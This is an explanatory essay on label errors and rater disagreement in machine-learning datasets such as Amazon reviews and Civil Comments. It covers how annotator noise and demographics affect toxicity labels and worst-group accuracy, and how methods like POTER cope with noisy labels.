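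The separate thresholds in step 3 matter because five-star reviews are common, and a model trained on such data tends to give five stars a high probability for every review. If the average five-star probability is 0.9 among reviews labelled five stars, a review labelled one star looks mislabelled only when its own five-star probability reaches 0.9.

The estimate for the whole collection is then

0.732 × 533,249 ≈ 390,338

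which is 3.9 percent of all the reviews. Checking only 1,000 adds little uncertainty, since chance in the sample would move the result only between about 3.8 and 4.1 percent.

The estimate depends much more on the definition of an error. A majority of workers preferred the model's rating in only 302 of the 732 cases. The other 430 had no majority for any answer, which may just mean that the review was mixed or vague. If only the 302 count as errors, the estimate falls to 1.6 percent.

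Nobody checked the 9.5 million reviews that the algorithm didn't flag. For ImageNet, a large set of photographs, Northcutt and colleagues also had experts check unflagged images. The experts found problems with 16 percent of them, which raised the estimated error rate from 6 to nearly 20 percent. A similar check would probably raise the Amazon figure less, because ImageNet has a thousand categories to confuse and these reviews had only three ratings.

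### Why 3.9 percent is not the figure for Amazon binary

The audit and Amazon binary share only the one-star and five-star ratings. A three-star review that reads like a five-star one counts as an error in the audit but can't occur in Amazon binary, which has no three-star reviews. Amazon binary does include two-star and four-star reviews, which the audit left out. Many of these are probably lukewarm, and a four-star review that is mostly about a faulty hinge could easily look negative.

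Balancing the labels can also change the error rate. Suppose a collection has one review each from 600 happy customers and 100 unhappy ones, and 1 in 200 of each group picks the wrong end of the rating scale. On average, the negative reviews then include 3 from happy customers, and the positive reviews include 0.5 from unhappy ones. Overall, 0.5 percent of the labels are wrong, but the share is 2.9 percent among negative reviews and 0.1 percent among positive ones. A balanced sample weights these two shares equally, so 1.5 percent of its labels are wrong, three times the rate in the full collection.

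IMDB film reviews are a closer comparison because they too have two labels and no middle ratings. The algorithm flagged 1,310 of the 25,000 test reviews, and crowd workers checked all the flagged reviews. They rejected the given label for 725 (2.9 percent of the test set), but a majority chose the opposite label for only 173 (0.7 percent).

A label error rate of one to three percent on Amazon binary would be too low to explain the failures with planted words, where accuracy fell by more than 40 points. It would matter more when comparing good classifiers. Zhang and colleagues' best network got 4.93 percent of the reviews wrong, and mislabeled reviews could account for a noticeable part of those errors.

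Northcutt and colleagues also found that a better score can come from copying label errors. They compared 34 image models on only the ImageNet photographs whose labels the crowd workers had corrected. The model that agreed best with the original, wrong labels came 29th on the corrected ones, and the model that had ranked last came first. The ranking on the whole test set hardly changed, because these photographs are a small part of it. The researchers did not repeat this comparison for the Amazon reviews.

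Workers accepted the labels of about 27 percent of the flagged reviews in the sample. If that rate holds for the whole collection, deleting every flagged review without a human check would remove roughly 143,000 reviews with acceptable labels. If the classifier has learned to treat "movie" as criticism, it will tend to flag positive reviews that contain the word. Deleting those reviews would remove the counterexamples, much as Chew and colleagues did on purpose when they planted the cue.

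### Ten raters and a cut at 0.5

In Civil Comments, the label depends on which raters happened to see the comment. Suppose 40 percent of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, and ten of them see it. On average four will call it toxic, but the number varies. The chance that at least five do so is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(10−k), summed over k = 5 to 10, ≈ 0.37

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of ten. If the rule requires more than half, the sum starts at k = 6 and the chance is only 0.17. The table gives both chances for other comments.

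| Share of all possible raters who would call the comment toxic | Chance of "at least half" of ten | Chance of "more than half" of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 40% | 37% | 17% |
| 50% | 62% | 38% |
| 60% | 83% | 63% |
| 70% | 95% | 85% |

More raters make the label more stable. If 40 percent of all raters would call a comment toxic, at least half of a random sample of one hundred would do so only about 3 percent of the time.

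The two rules differ only for comments whose raters split evenly, but a paper's description may not make clear which rule applies. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) state that they cut the CivilComments-WILDS scores at 0.5 but do not say which label a score of exactly 0.5 gets. "Majority vote" suggests that an even split counts as non-toxic, while "a threshold of 0.5" could mean either. Anyone who rebuilds the labels from the raw scores should check the code of the version they want to match, because the choice changes both how many comments are labeled toxic and how doubtful those labels are.

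The toxic label is wrong most often, because many more comments fall below the cutoff and can cross it by chance. Suppose 30 percent of people find each of 100 comments toxic, and 70 percent find each of another 20 toxic. Under an "at least half" rule, about 15 of the 100 and 19 of the 20 get the toxic label, so 44 percent of the toxic labels go to comments that most people would not find toxic. A "more than half" rule lowers that share to 22 percent. Real comments have a different mix, but a high share of borderline comments would produce the same effect.

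Borderline comments seem common. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) scores disagreement among raters from 0 to 1 and finds that most Civil Comments fall between 0.4 and 0.8, while most comments in a similar Wikipedia dataset fall between 0 and 0.1. The difference between the two datasets is large, although the scores depend on the formula and are not the percentage of raters who disagreed.

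### Who the raters are

Having enough raters would even out chance variation in the labels, but not differences between groups of raters. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three groups of American crowd workers rate the same 25,500 Civil Comments. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and the control group as neither. Five people from each group rated every comment, giving 382,500 ratings. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third were sampled without regard to either identity.

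The ratings ran from −2 for "very toxic" to 1 for "not toxic". On about 12 percent of the comments, the average rating of either specialised group differed from the control group's by at least one point. Gaps this large occurred on about 6 percent of comments for identity attacks and less than 1 percent for threats and profanity, though those scales had only three points.

Some of these differences must be due to chance, because each average comes from only five people. If every rater had an even chance of answering "toxic" or "not toxic", two groups of five from the same population would differ by at least a point on 11 percent of comments. Most comments are less divisive than that, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole 12 percent. Comparing two groups of five control raters would show how much chance explains.

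Overall, no group was much stricter than another. The control group's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ group. They were 0.986 times those of the African American group, which was not a statistically significant difference. The histograms of disagreement were about equally wide in both directions. A site that replaced its raters with members of these groups would therefore flag about as many comments, but not the same set.

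The comments with the strongest disagreement show how labels could change with the choice of raters. Four of five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. Conversely, all five African American raters objected to a comment that made an insinuation about a killer being black and the victims white, while no control rater did. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the hundred largest differences, so they are extreme cases.

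The comment about gay family members is directly relevant to the identity shortcut. If the original crowd often marked such comments as toxic, a classifier that reacts to "gay" has accurately learned its raters' habits, and a test using labels from the same crowd would count its toxic predictions as correct. Its errors on these comments would appear only when tested against other raters' labels or on sentences with labels fixed in advance.

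Comments that mention an identity made up 71 percent of those on which groups of raters strongly disagreed, and about 49 percent of those with no disagreement. Goyal and colleagues recommend specialised raters for comments that mention an identity. The figures partly support this, but any two groups might differ on comments about race and sexuality.

Goyal and colleagues also screened the workers before the study. Candidates had to answer at least 75 percent of 50 test questions correctly, and the hiring company chose those with the best scores. This probably removed some people with unusual views of toxicity, so an unscreened crowd might disagree more.

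Toxicity labels vary with raters' attitudes as well as their identities. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues (2022) found that raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Adding more raters doesn't cancel this tendency if most of them share it.

### Models trained on different raters

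Goyal and colleagues trained a BERT model on each group's ratings and measured its AUC on three test sets, one of which is a synthetic set of template sentences.

| Test set | Control raters | LGBTQ raters | African American raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

Of the three models, the one trained on LGBTQ ratings performs best on both sets of short test sentences and worst on Civil Comments. The original crowd labeled the Civil Comments test set, so a model loses points there wherever it has learned to label comments differently from that crowd. The poor result on Civil Comments therefore does not by itself show that the LGBTQ raters produced the poorest training data.

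This model also had a better BPSN AUC than the control model for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and a slightly better one for "gay", meaning it was less likely to score harmless sentences with these words above toxic sentences without them. The model trained on African American ratings improved for "muslim" but got worse for "gay" and "queer". The changes may partly reflect differences between training runs, but they suggest that choosing different raters can weaken an identity shortcut without changing the training method. They also suggest that using raters from one minority doesn't necessarily improve results for another.

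### Scoring against each rater

A yes/no label decided by majority vote doesn't record how many raters disagreed. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, a classifier that flags it gets full credit, although four raters would say it was wrong. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) instead compare each prediction with every rater's opinion. They first estimate how consistently each rater labels the same comment, so that a careless click doesn't count as a real difference of opinion. Measured this way, the classifier's AUC on a comment toxicity task fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

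A better model could not close the whole gap between 0.95 and 0.73, because any classifier that gives one answer per comment will contradict some people when they disagree. The 0.95 mainly measures how well the model predicts the annotators' collective judgment, while the 0.73 is closer to what an individual reader would experience.

Much of the disagreement may come from some raters being stricter than others on all comments. *Jury Learning* (2022) cites a result in which a toxicity model predicted individual ratings far more accurately once it had a single offset for each rater. But an offset can't represent a rater who is stricter about insults to one group than to another, and that kind of difference would create a false link between identity and toxicity.

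Developers could also keep the disagreement in the training data. Goyal and colleagues trained their models on the fraction of raters who called a comment toxic instead of a yes/no label. With s for that fraction and p for the model's probability, the usual loss becomes

−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = s. A comment with a score of 0.4 then no longer counts the same as one that nobody found toxic, and a single rater's vote can't flip its label. This does nothing about a prejudice that the raters share.

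### Uncertain identity mentions

The identity annotations that define the groups are also uncertain, and Jo and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5 to them, as with the toxicity scores. If four of ten raters saw a reference to Muslims in a comment, it is therefore labeled as not mentioning them. The choice of rule affects many comments, which is one reason Reichert and colleagues counted more mentions than are labeled in CivilComments-WILDS.

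Wrong group annotations tend to make groups look more alike. Suppose a classifier flags 30 percent of harmless comments that mention a group and 10 percent of the others. If a fifth of the comments filed under the group don't really mention it, the measured rate there is

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 percent

and part of the gap has disappeared. The cut also favours outright mentions over allusions, because almost everyone notices the word "Muslim" and fewer people notice a remark about "that religion". A test based on these groups could overlook a classifier's trouble with allusions.

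### The highest score a group can reach

If 20 percent of a group's test labels are wrong, a classifier that judges every comment correctly scores 80 percent on that group. More generally, let a be the classifier's true accuracy on the group and e the share of wrong labels. If the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with the labelling errors, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second term arises because a wrong prediction matches a wrong label when there are only two choices. With e = 0.2, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90 percent scores 74 percent, and one with a true accuracy of 80 percent scores 68 percent. Noise reduces the difference between them from 10 points to 6. A score of 70 percent, which is typical of the better methods on the sixteen groups of Civil Comments, would correspond to a true accuracy of 83 percent.

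Nobody has measured e for these groups, so this can't be used as a correction. But it does affect how to interpret a low worst-group score, because even a classifier that ignores identity would show a gap between two groups if raters disagree more about one than the other.

Label noise can also hide a shortcut. The formula assumes that raters and the classifier err independently, but both may react to the same words. If raters wrongly label some harmless comments toxic because the comments mention gay people, a classifier that makes the same mistake will be marked correct on them. It can then score above 80 percent even when 20 percent of the labels are wrong.

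Relabelling a sample from each of the sixteen groups with many more raters would help separate these cases. The smallest group has 520 test comments, so this would cost little compared with training and comparing a dozen methods. Goyal and colleagues' ratings are public and cover two of the identities, but five raters per rater group are too few to settle whether a borderline comment is toxic.

### Why some remedies pick up wrong labels

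Several remedies for shortcuts give more weight to training examples that the model gets wrong, because the shortcut is assumed to fail on them. But a good model also appears to make a mistake when it judges a mislabeled example correctly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training comments are mislabeled, and a first model judges 92 percent of comments correctly, whether or not their labels are right. It then disagrees with 72 of the 900 correct labels and 92 of the 100 wrong ones, so more than half of its apparent mistakes are label errors. If a second model is trained with each of these 164 comments counted six times, as Just Train Twice might do, the wrong labels go from 10 percent of the training weight to 31 percent.

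Jo and colleagues propose POTER, a method that does not use the model's mistakes. It needs a small validation set with identity annotations, from which it takes a reference set of comments that go against the suspected cue. On Civil Comments, these are non-toxic comments that mention an identity and toxic comments that don't. A pretrained BERT turns every comment into a vector, so that comments with similar content have vectors that are close together.

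The method then uses *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to rearrange one collection of points so that it matches another. The cost of a move is the squared distance between the points, and POTER allows moves only between comments with the same label. For each training comment i, the calculation yields a number f_i, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that comment carried more weight. The training weight is proportional to

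exp(−f_i / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights differ. Suppose "The bridge reopens on Monday" carries a toxic label by mistake. It lies far from the toxic comments in the reference set, so f_i is large and the comment gets little weight. POTER also rescales the weights so that the toxic and non-toxic classes count equally.

Jo and colleagues tested several methods under label noise by flipping each training label in CivilComments-WILDS with a probability of 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent. AFR stands for automatic feature reweighting, and KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the sixteen groups, averaged over three runs.

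| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 69.0 ± 0.9 | 57.6 ± 3.0 | 57.2 ± 3.6 | 50.1 ± 6.8 |
| AFR | 66.2 ± 1.8 | 64.6 ± 2.1 | 65.4 ± 1.4 | 63.3 ± 0.4 |
| KNN-RAD | 69.6 ± 0.0 | 65.0 ± 1.0 | 62.7 ± 1.4 | 62.9 ± 2.8 |
| POTER | 71.0 ± 0.6 | 68.4 ± 1.4 | 64.2 ± 0.9 | 63.1 ± 1.7 |

Group DRO loses 11 points at the first step and 19 in total, as expected, because it keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. AFR loses only 3, which is surprising, since it also gives extra weight to the model's mistakes. Jo and colleagues explain that the amount of extra weight is chosen using the validation set. With noisy labels, the best validation scores come from an amount close to zero, so AFR does little except balance toxic and non-toxic comments.

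Balancing the classes is enough to keep AFR level with the two methods designed for noisy labels, which is further evidence that the shortage of toxic comments is the main difficulty in this benchmark. Jo and colleagues draw the same conclusion. On Waterbirds, where balancing the classes doesn't help the rare groups, AFR fell from 88.3 to 52.9 percent at the highest noise level, while POTER fell only from 90.9 to 85.3. POTER's advantage on Civil Comments is clear only at 10 percent noise. The table doesn't include a model with balanced classes and no other remedy, so it doesn't show whether POTER adds anything to balancing.

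The noise in this test is more severe than the percentages suggest. About 11 percent of the training comments are toxic, so flipping one label in ten moves far more comments into the toxic class than out of it. By the training counts, 46 percent of the comments then labelled toxic were originally labelled non-toxic, and at 30 percent noise the figure is 77 percent. Remarkably, at least one method still gets above 60 percent.

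Random flips also differ from real labelling errors. They can label an open threat "non-toxic", which ten raters would hardly ever do, and they affect all identities equally. Real errors are concentrated in borderline comments and perhaps in particular groups. Jo and colleagues tested concentrated noise only on images. With 60 percent of the labels wrong in the two rarest groups of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 7.5 percent for KNN-RAD and 78.3 percent for POTER. However, POTER used a validation set with correct labels, and it isn't obvious who could supply one for borderline comments about race or sexuality.
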